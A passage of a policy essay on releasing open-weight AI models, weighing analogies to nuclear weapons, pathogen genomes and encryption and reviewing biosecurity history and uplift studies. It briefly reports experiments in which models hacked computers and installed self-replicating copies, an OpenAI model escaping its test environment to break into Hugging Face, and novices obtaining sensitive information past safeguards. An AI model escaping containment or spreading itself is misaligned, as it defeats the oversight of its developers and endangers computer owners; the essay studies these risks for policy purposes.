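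Huang's strongest objection is that AI chips are something the Chinese can "make themselves". Patel cited estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power, because export controls keep it from buying the most advanced chip-making machines. Huang replied that China has plenty of energy and can connect more of its weaker chips. He said Huawei had shipped millions of chips and that Chinese researchers were making up for scarce hardware with better algorithms.

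Patel asked why Chinese companies would then want Nvidia's chips, and Huang said it was because they are better. He also said that the United States has a hundred times more computing power than anywhere else. These claims support Patel's case more than Huang's. If American chips are better and Chinese developers are short of computing power, selling them chips should help them train stronger models sooner, even if they could train weaker ones without help. Huang is more convincing when he says that controls can't deny China powerful AI altogether. Developers can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but a country has no such substitute for enriched uranium or plutonium.

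AI Frontiers adds that the chokepoint weakens over time. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to develop replacements. Better software also reduces the number of chips a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, while physics fixes what a bomb needs. A developer can also save on training costs by using a stronger model's outputs, as American officials accused Moonshot of doing.

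Chip controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind the frontier. Their best open-weight model trails the best public closed model by only a few months. The controls may explain why these developers haven't fully caught up, but nobody can observe what they would have built with unlimited chips.

Even perfect controls on chips would protect only the training stage. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people benefit from the chips used to train the model without owning any themselves. The closest nuclear equivalent would be enriched uranium that anyone could copy for free.

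Chips still limit how much people can do with a published model. Patel pointed out that a million copies of an AI hacker are much more dangerous than a thousand, and each copy needs computing power. Controls on chips could restrain a foreign government that wants to run a stolen or published model on a huge scale, but they would do little about a criminal who needs only one copy and can rent the hardware for an afternoon.

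| Feature | A nuclear weapon | Advanced AI chips | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Each bomb needs more scarce material | Each chip needs an advanced factory | Almost nothing |
| Possibility of recall | A state can dismantle its weapons, as South Africa did | Difficult after sale, though chips become outdated | None |
| Scarce inputs | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Machines that one company makes | None to copy; costly hardware to run the largest models |
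| Available substitutes | No other weapon has the same effect on world politics | Weaker Chinese chips, in larger numbers | Other open models, usually months behind the best closed ones |
| Offense-defense balance | Little direct defense, so states rely on threats of retaliation | Depends on the models people run | Unsettled |
| Breadth of ordinary use | None for the weapon, though reactors supply power | Business, science and games | Very broad |
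| Visibility of possession or use | Tests and radioactive material leave traces | Large data centers are visible, but single chips are easy to hide | Outsiders can't see what people do on their own computers |

### Should governments try to stop AI from spreading?

Scholars have drawn lessons for AI from very different parts of nuclear history. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review into four groups, on the early development of the technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. The last group draws on the regulation of nuclear power plants and other risky industries rather than nuclear weapons, and its main lesson is that developers should prevent harm and build a strong safety culture. One work in the group recommends requiring developers to show that certain risks are below a set limit. People can apply that idea to a model's release without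 believing the model is a weapon.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors published an ambitious strategy for dealing with superintelligence, which includes limiting AI's spread. Governments would deter one another from seizing a dominant lead in AI, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. The deterrence part adapts the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. With AI, each country would hold back because its rivals could sabotage its projects with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers.

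A rival could sabotage an AI project by wrecking its data center during a training run, but no attack could eliminate a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. The strategy's plan for keeping AI from rogue actors therefore includes securing weights as well as controlling chips. Publishing a sufficiently dangerous model would defeat that plan.

AI Frontiers rejects this whole approach for three reasons. One is the weakness of the chip chokepoint. Another is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, so controls that treat AI as a weapon would interfere with a great deal of ordinary business. This is a strong objection to restricting AI in general, but it applies much less to narrower rules. Amodei's proposal, for example, would cover only models trained with a very large amount of computing power, and the government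 could block one only over the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes these dangers worse.

The third reason is that AI's strategic value rises gradually. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas an old AI model is merely worse than a new one. The nuclear treaty could therefore permanently divide countries by whether they had exploded a bomb before 1967. A rule for AI would have to keep changing its threshold as models improved and the previous year's dangerous ability became common.

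Supporters of stricter control can reply that particular abilities may have thresholds even if general ability does not. A model that completes a network attack is much more useful to a criminal than one that gets halfway. AI Frontiers also accepts that a breakthrough to superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, though it considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. Whether the nuclear comparison fits therefore depends partly on whether and when such a breakthrough will happen, and people who expect one soon have more reason to use the comparison.

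The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons also took enormous effort, which included an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It argues that the effort was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. If AI models have no similar bottleneck, trying to prevent their spread could take as much effort and achieve less.

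Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, recommends using "adaptation buffers" instead. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* explains the term as the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it becomes widely available. The preparation time that AISI measured for cyberattacks is one example. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* similarly predicts that, as open-weight models improve, managing AI will look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than nuclear nonproliferation.

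The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. AI Frontiers concedes that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and Amodei wants to keep chips from China during a few critical years. Both describe a delay, which helps only if defenders can finish their work before the next open model arrives.

### What happened when governments tried

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons internationally failed. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium and all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, would have had to stop trying to build one before then, and it rejected the plan. One explanation, Hatz reports, is that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American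 dominance.

An agreement on open-weight models could fail for the same reason. American companies have the strongest closed models, while Chinese companies have gained users around the world by publishing the weights of their models. If the United States asked everyone to stop publishing weights, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the rule would protect the American lead. An agreement may still be possible, but the Baruch Plan suggests that both countries would have to give something up at about the same time.

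In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower tried a more generous approach, called Atoms for Peace. The United States would help other countries use nuclear technology for energy, medicine and research if they promised not to build weapons. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* credits the program with preparing the way for the institutions that still govern nuclear technology.

Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In 1974, India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, which it described as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporters formed a group to tighten their rules.

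Developers who publish weights rely on similar promises when their licenses forbid harmful uses. A license may deter a company with a reputation to protect, but it can't stop someone willing to break it. Canada could at least withhold future supplies and technical help, while a developer who discovers that a customer has misused published weights can withhold only the next version.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, was more successful. It let five countries keep their weapons but committed them to negotiate disarmament. The others gave up the right to build a bomb, accepted inspections, and were promised help with peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers had failed to agree in 1946, but by the 1960s each could destroy the other, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

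In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Four had them at the time, and nine have them today. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes a more specific forecast by his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, who thought eight more countries might acquire the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually built weapons, though South Africa later dismantled its own. Pakistan and North Korea also built them but were not on McNamara's list.

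The low number of nuclear-armed states is good evidence that a dangerous technology doesn't have to spread to everyone who could afford it, but weaker evidence that the treaty limited the spread. Kennedy and McNamara may have overestimated how many governments wanted a bomb, and American promises of military protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to build one. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it.

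AI policy has no close equivalent to some of these causes. The treaty binds governments, of which there are about 200, while anyone with an internet connection can download published weights. Several proposals in Hatz's review do copy the treaty's central bargain, offering countries a share of AI's benefits if they accept limits on the most dangerous systems. An American offer of that kind would have to overcome the memory of June 2026, when an export order cut foreign customers off from Anthropic's models overnight. A country that already has a good open-weight model on its own computers also has less to gain from the bargain.

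### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 as a result of Eisenhower's speech, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects civilian facilities to check that nuclear material isn't used in weapons. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international body on a similar scale for AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, pointed to the agency as a guide when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb.

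Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) rejects nuclear governance as a model for AI because the two technologies are so different. Most of the researchers Hatz reviews also doubt that governments could directly copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). AI changes faster than international organizations do, private companies lead its development, and countries don't agree on its dangers as they agreed on those of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. The IAEA also has limited power. Its inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret weapons program before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea expelled them before it tested a bomb in 2006.

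The agency's basic method would also fail for weights. Inspectors compare how much nuclear material a country reports with how much they measure, and they treat a shortage as a sign that some may have gone elsewhere. Copying a model leaves the original file in place, so nothing is missing. An inspector could confirm that a company holds its weights securely today but could not use this kind of accounting to prove that no copy exists outside the company.

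Inspectors would have a better chance of monitoring chips than model weights. Mauricio Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking compliance with nuclear arms agreements if governments focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance. An agency might count the chips in large data centers and verify what kind of training they were used for. It could then learn about a powerful new model while the weights were still private and a decision about releasing them could still make a difference.

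AI Frontiers instead favors building on bodies that set standards for widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. Amodei, too, now favors an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers and can ground them later if they prove unsafe. He wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model. It could do either with a closed model, but it can't recall published weights, so an agency would have to finish its tests before the developer published them.

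## Is publishing a model like publishing a dangerous pathogen?

Biology is a closer comparison than nuclear physics for a technology that spreads as a file. Building a nuclear weapon from a design requires uranium or plutonium, which very few people can get. Making a pathogen from its genome, the complete sequence of its genetic code, requires laboratory skill and materials, which are much more common.

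People who bring up pathogens in the debate over AI models may be making any of three claims. A model might escape its developer's control and spread by itself, like a virus from a laboratory. Its weights might be hazardous information, like a genome that scientists shouldn't publish. Or the model might help somebody make a biological weapon. Only the first two claims are analogies. The third is about the model itself, and researchers can test it. Someone can reject both analogies and still think a particular model is too dangerous to publish.

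### Could a model escape and spread?

A virus copies itself inside its hosts, so one escaped sample can start an epidemic without anyone's help. Published models have mostly spread because people chose to download them.

But models are getting better at spreading without people. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could copy themselves and keep the copies running, and found that they still faced significant obstacles, such as losing track of earlier information. Less than a year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported an experiment in which models broke into other computers and installed working copies of themselves, which could then do the same. This is evidence that models can spread, but not that they are spreading outside experiments. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of its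 test environment, but acting on someone else's computers is different from copying itself onto them.

The strongest models would have trouble spreading because of their size. Few computers could hold and run a copy of Kimi K3, for example, and their owners would have a good chance of noticing it. Smaller models could run on many more computers but are usually worse at breaking into them.

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is a better comparison than a virus that infects people. In November 1988 the Morris worm infected an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. Programmers worked out how it spread and had fixes ready within days. A worm that carried a capable model might be harder to stop, because it could look for new flaws as people repaired the old ones.

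If a model can spread by itself, publishing it lets anyone remove its safeguards and let it spread. Companies that rent out the model could then no longer stop it by withdrawing their service. This is a good reason to test for the ability before release, but the concern doesn't apply to models that can't spread by themselves.

Anthropic handles its models under AI Safety Levels based on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stronger containment for more dangerous organisms. This approach works for a model on the developer's own computers, but it offers little guidance on how to publish one safely, because publishing the weights means deliberately giving up containment.

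### Weights as hazardous information

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Detailed data can be hazardous, as in his example of a lethal pathogen's genome. An idea can also be hazardous without any details, since people may try something once they know it is possible. A developer who publishes a model's weights spreads data. Even if the weights stay private, announcing that the model has a dangerous new ability spreads an idea, which may encourage others to train a model with the same ability.

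Model weights only partly fit Bostrom's definition of an information hazard. A genome describes an organism, and a virologist can learn from reading it, but weights aren't true or false and nobody can read them. The danger comes from what the model tells people or does for them, so weights are partly hazardous information and partly a working tool.

Still, the two are alike in the ways that make publication permanent, since both are cheap to copy and impossible to recall.

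| Feature | A dangerous pathogen's genome | A powerful open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Possibility of recall | None once the sequence is public | None once the weights are public |
| Scarce inputs | Laboratory skill, equipment and materials to make the organism | A very expensive training run, and costly hardware for the largest models |
| Available substitutes | Many other published genomes, and samples from nature | Other open models, usually months behind the best closed ones |
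| Offense-defense balance | Helps researchers prepare, but could help an attacker | Unsettled, and different for software and biology |
| Breadth of ordinary use | Research and public health | Very broad, from programming to medicine |
| Visibility of possession or use | Nobody can see who has the file, but suppliers can check orders for materials | Outsiders can't see what people do on their own computers |

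The main difference is that a model works as soon as someone loads it on a suitable computer, whereas a pathogen's genome can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into an organism. Companies that make DNA to order can check what customers are ordering and who they are before supplying the DNA.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, but for biological weapons it mostly produces text, and a person still has to do the laboratory work, just as they would with a published genome.

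However, a model might make those steps easier. Unlike a genome, a model can answer questions and suggest why an experiment failed. If models become good at this, they will raise the risk from every dangerous genome that scientists have already published. People who judged a genome safe to publish because few at the time had the skills to use it can't take it back if that changes.

Restricting a model also prevents much more legitimate use, because few people outside research and public health need a pathogen's genome, while millions have ordinary uses for a capable model. A developer may be able to preserve some of that use by removing only the dangerous knowledge, for example by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, much as a journal might print a paper without its methods. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei also mentions research with the company AE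 Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Biologists have run into problems when they tried to remove the dangerous part of a publication.

### From Asilomar to the 1918 virus

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might accidentally create a new disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas in 1976 and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated.

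Asilomar, which people often cite as proof that scientists can restrain themselves, is a better precedent for pausing research than for deciding what to publish. The participants worried about accidents and mostly set aside deliberate misuse. Only a few laboratories could do the work, and they could loosen the rules later if the danger turned out to be small. A developer that has published a model's weights can't tighten the rules after discovering a serious danger.

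In October 2005, American researchers published the last parts of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, and a second team reported that it had rebuilt the virus. They wanted to learn why it had killed so many people and to help others prepare for the next pandemic. Before publication, the government consulted its new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which unanimously concluded that the benefits of publishing outweighed the risks.

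The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy objected in The New York Times that publishing the genome was worse than publishing the design of an atomic bomb, because the virus would be easier to make. No known attack has used the sequence in the two decades since. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence about a rare disaster, and it reflects how many people had the necessary skills during those years.

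### The bird flu papers

The board reached a different decision six years later. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed about 60 percent of those known to have caught it. Both teams wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic.

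On December 20, 2011, the US government announced that it had accepted the board's advice and asked the two scientists and their journals, *Science* and *Nature*, to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Board members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They compared the moment to Asilomar and to physicists' work on nuclear weapons in the 1940s, according to statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In January, influenza researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days.

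The request was voluntary. No system existed for giving legitimate researchers the redacted details, and the journals accepted redaction in principle only if the government created one, as Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reported.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 participants in Geneva in February 2012, and they favored publishing both papers in full. At the end of March the NSABB reviewed revised versions and reversed its position. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, after further corrections.

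In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not allow anyone to misuse the research in the near term, partly because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. New evidence suggested that the details could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The board also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could still help an attacker almost immediately, while its benefits would come slowly because existing surveillance was too weak to use it.

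The US government accepted the majority's advice on April 20, and the papers came out in May and June. The Dutch government had treated Fouchier's manuscript as a controlled export. He therefore needed a permit to send it to *Science*, much as Bernstein had needed a license to publish his encryption code.

The board reversed its decision partly because the papers and the evidence about their benefits had changed, so the reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was wrong. The board also had no practical alternative, because nobody had a way to share the details selectively.

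### Sharing secrets with vetted researchers

The WHO participants rejected a system of selective access for several reasons. The laboratories that needed the details were scattered across many countries with different laws. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories qualified, and the details would then have had to stay secret after reaching all of them. Redaction also wouldn't have hidden much, because both teams had used familiar methods and an expert could have worked out what was missing. They thought a system might be useful in future but could not be ready in time for these papers.

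In testimony for the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), Philip Campbell, then the editor of *Nature*, asked who would hold restricted data, who would choose the recipients, and how anything sent to a university could remain confidential. *Nature* had decided in 2012 that it would generally not redact key findings or send them only to selected people. All 18 voting members of the NSABB called for a controlled-access system that same year, but in 2017 experts were still proposing who might run one.

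Vetted access to a closed AI model avoids the worst of these problems. A researcher who receives the full text of a paper can forward it, but someone who uses a model through the developer's service never gets the weights. They could leak the model's answers, but not its ability to answer new questions. The developer can also keep records of their use and end their access. A biologist could fill the gaps in a redacted paper, but reconstructing withheld weights would take an expensive training run.

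Monitoring has already caught some worrying uses of AI models. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, made public in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. Anthropic stopped them, though Gounder points out that no law required it to. If the scientists had been running published weights on their own computers, the company would have had no requests to examine.

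Sharing the weights themselves with vetted researchers brings back the bird flu problem, since one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to make them public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a copy on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download it.

Someone still has to decide who gets hosted access. In June 2026 the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for American companies and federal agencies first. That might be acceptable in a short emergency, but a similar rule for a model that helps with disease surveillance would exclude the countries where outbreaks are most likely to begin. The NSABB worried about this kind of exclusion in 2012. Hosted access also doesn't suit research on how models work internally.

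### Rules for research since 2012

The bird flu dispute convinced many officials that review for dangerous research should start before a manuscript is finished. The NSABB argued that institutions should identify such research before anyone had done the experiments. In March 2012, the US government began requiring agencies to review the research they funded on 15 listed pathogens and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment.

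In 2014, after several safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for "gain-of-function" studies expected to make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and instead required a special review of such projects before funding them. The government issued a broader policy in 2024.

In an executive order in May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, the White House promised stricter limits within a few months. The deadlines passed without a new policy, Reason (2025) reported that September. The government approved one on July 20, 2026, and released it eight days later. It prohibits federal funding for research that poses the greatest dangers to society without comparable benefits, including dangerous gain-of-function work. Researchers, their institutions and the funding agency must each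 confirm that a project is not in a prohibited category, and an independent body will review potentially dangerous studies, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the federal office for health emergencies.

Some infectious disease experts think the new limits could leave the country less prepared for a pandemic, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). The policy also creates a group of agencies to monitor how AI is changing biology, but it does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects, Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports.

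One change in these rules could be useful for AI policy. The older rules relied on a list of pathogens, which experts criticized for covering harmless experiments and missing dangerous ones that used anything not on the list. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research instead. An AI rule based on the amount of computation used in training can likewise cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Testing what a model can do is closer to the new approach.

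The method of enforcement is harder to copy. American biosafety policy works largely by threatening to withhold federal grants, which the companies that train leading AI models don't depend on. An AI rule would need another means of enforcement, such as a licensing law. It should also avoid biosafety policy's secrecy about decisions. GAO, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found that the health department did not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public.

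Export rules can encourage the publication they are meant to prevent. Lawyers told the National Academies in 2017 that stricter controls might lead researchers to skip government security reviews and rely on the exemption for published work. The AI Diffusion Rule left a similar loophole by exempting published weights.

### How much do models help novices?

Language models do very well on written biology tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. But those experts already knew how to work in a laboratory, and the fear is that models will help people who don't.

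In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices working on hard biology problems at a computer. Some could use several leading models, while the others had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9, and they beat experts on three of the four tests experts also took. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

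Practical work gave a much less dramatic result. The largest public trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working without instructors on five tasks that stood in for steps in making a virus.

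Four of the 77 people with models completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models made success less likely, to 2.62. So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a considerable benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

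Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that many had gone wrong before they needed any hands-on skill. Many people had taken the result as a sign that such skill, which nobody can learn from text alone, was still a strong barrier. But one task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, of whom 12, or 21 percent, finished the task. Only 29 had actually used a combination that could work, so the success rate among those with a real chance was as high as 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice, but they found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes.

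This makes the trial less reassuring, though it doesn't show that newer models would have helped many more people succeed, because those who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical work anyway. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that security experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience, since basic laboratory skills could be enough for some kinds of misuse.

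The trial is useful for decisions about publishing weights because the developers' safety filters were off, so participants used the models much as they could use open weights with the safeguards removed. But the models date from mid-2025, and people can already download more capable ones. The trial also compared access to the models with access to the internet alone. Researchers would have to compare a new model with the open models people already have to measure its marginal risk.

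### Is attack faster than defense in biology?

The signatories of the July 2026 letter argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers'. Amodei replied that biology may be different. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while a defense would take years even in the best case. His example of such a defense is Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up vaccine development during the Covid-19 pandemic. He does not present this risk as an established fact, and he wants developers to test models for it before release.

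The history of Covid-19 vaccines supports much of his argument. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and vaccine designers started work from it within days, so open biological information clearly helped defenders. But the first American authorization came in December, and supplying the rest of the world took far longer. Better models might shorten the design stage, but it was already short. Most of the time went on trials, manufacturing and distribution, which a model can't complete by producing better answers. Software is different because a finished patch can reach millions of computers in a day.

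One possible reply is that an attack would be slow too, because the attacker needs materials, equipment and practice. Most novices in the 2025 trial failed with or without a model. This is true for now, but it depends on models continuing to give little help with laboratory work, so it's a weak basis for an irreversible decision.

A better reply is that defenders can prepare before an attack, and many defenses work without anyone knowing which pathogen is coming. Suppliers can check orders for genetic material, health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks, and governments can store protective equipment and improve the air in buildings. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a plan with nine layers of defense. It assumes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a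 state weapons program. AI can strengthen some of these layers, and Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) discusses its use in disease surveillance. Such defenses would also help against natural outbreaks, so they are worth having even if no one attacks.

This reply shows that withholding dangerous models can't be the only protection, and that a model too risky to publish today might be safer to publish once the defenses exist. It doesn't show that publishing before then is safe. A developer can hold the weights back and decide later, as officials could have done with the swine flu vaccine in 1976.

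The claim that defenders need open weights is also weaker in biology than in computer security. Almost every organization has software to protect, and many might want a model's help. Far fewer people design vaccines or run disease surveillance, and most of them work for laboratories, companies and health agencies that a developer can identify. Vetted access could therefore reach most of the people who need a model's most dangerous biological abilities, if it includes those outside the developer's country.

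## How can a release be judged when the analogies disagree?

The five analogies support conflicting decisions about the same model. People use open-source software and encryption to argue for publishing weights, nuclear weapons and pathogens to argue for holding them back, and guns to argue for either. Comparing the features of these five cases explains much of the conflict. But to decide about a particular model, a developer or a government also needs to estimate how much releasing it would add to what people can already do.

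### Where the conflict comes from

| Feature | Open-source software | Encryption | Guns | Nuclear weapons | Pathogen genomes | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Price of another gun | Very high | Almost nothing | Users can't copy it | Almost nothing |
| Possibility of recall | None | None | Difficult | States can dismantle them | None | Immediate | None |
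| Scarce inputs | Few | Few | Few | Uranium or plutonium | Laboratory skill and materials | Training run and hardware | Training run, and hardware for the largest |
| Available substitutes | Many | Many | Many | None | Many | Other hosted models, weaker open ones | Usually older open models |
| Offense-defense balance | Mixed, better if users install patches | Mostly protects the user | More carrying seems to raise violence | Little direct defense | Defense is slow | Developer can favor defenders | Unsettled |
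| Breadth of ordinary use | Very broad | Very broad | Moderate | None | Narrow | Very broad | Very broad |
| Visibility of possession or use | Low | Partial | Partial | High | Low until someone orders materials | High for the developer | Low |

An open-weight model resembles both encryption and a pathogen's genome in that anyone can copy it and nobody can recall it. People who compare it to encryption conclude that controls are futile because copies will spread anyway, while people who compare it to a pathogen conclude, for the same reason, that developers must be careful. The argument for care applies until someone publishes the model, after which the argument that controls are futile applies.

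The analogies also disagree about whether a release would help attackers or defenders more. Encryption mostly protects its user, while a defense against a new pathogen can take years to develop. Each analogy may be right about a different ability, since a single model may both repair software and help someone make a biological virus. A developer therefore has to judge each ability separately, but unless it can remove one, it must publish or withhold the whole model.

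The analogies also disagree about whether there is a scarce input that governments can control. The nuclear analogy suggests that there is, and the encryption analogy suggests that there isn't. The nuclear analogy is closer to the truth while a developer is training a model, but the encryption analogy fits better once the weights are public.

When a developer publishes a model instead of hosting it, strangers can copy it, nobody can withdraw it, and nobody can see how people use it. The model's abilities and ordinary uses are the same either way. If a model is as powerful as a bomb, that is a reason to worry about the hosted version too. Anyone who argues against publication in particular has to explain what harm those three changes would cause.

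### RAND's comparison of four technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study (Vermeer, 2024), compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four partly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same ways as these technologies. He concludes that none is a perfect match and that different kinds of AI may suit different kinds of rules.

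| What the AI is like | Governance that may fit |
|---|---|
| It could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor | A broad international structure like the one for nuclear technology |
| It poses minimal risks | A model like the one for the internet |
| It is accessible but may pose great risks | A model like the one for genetic engineering |

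Vermeer advises caution about copying how governments handled encryption. He also finds that software and other things without physical form are far harder to govern than physical things. Rules for nonphysical things are often necessary but not enough, and effective governance has mostly focused on physical assets.

His conditions are more useful than a single analogy because different models can meet different conditions, and so can one model at different times. A very large model may meet the nuclear conditions during training, when it depends on big data centers, and the genetic engineering conditions once anyone can download it.

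But anyone applying the conditions still has to make the hardest judgment, which is whether a given model's risks are "minimal" or "great". Z.ai had to decide this about GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company reported a score of 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower.

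*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai first gave only selected security partners access to the model, then published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with them. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. Concordia had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so it was not an independent observer, but Z.ai did delay releasing the weights.

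The company also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over to a downloaded copy.

On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April but given only to trusted defenders. Vonk (2026) summarizes the results in *Open weights, no brakes*. On a test of building complete attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 percent, Mythos Preview in 6 percent, and GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, in none.

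One Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

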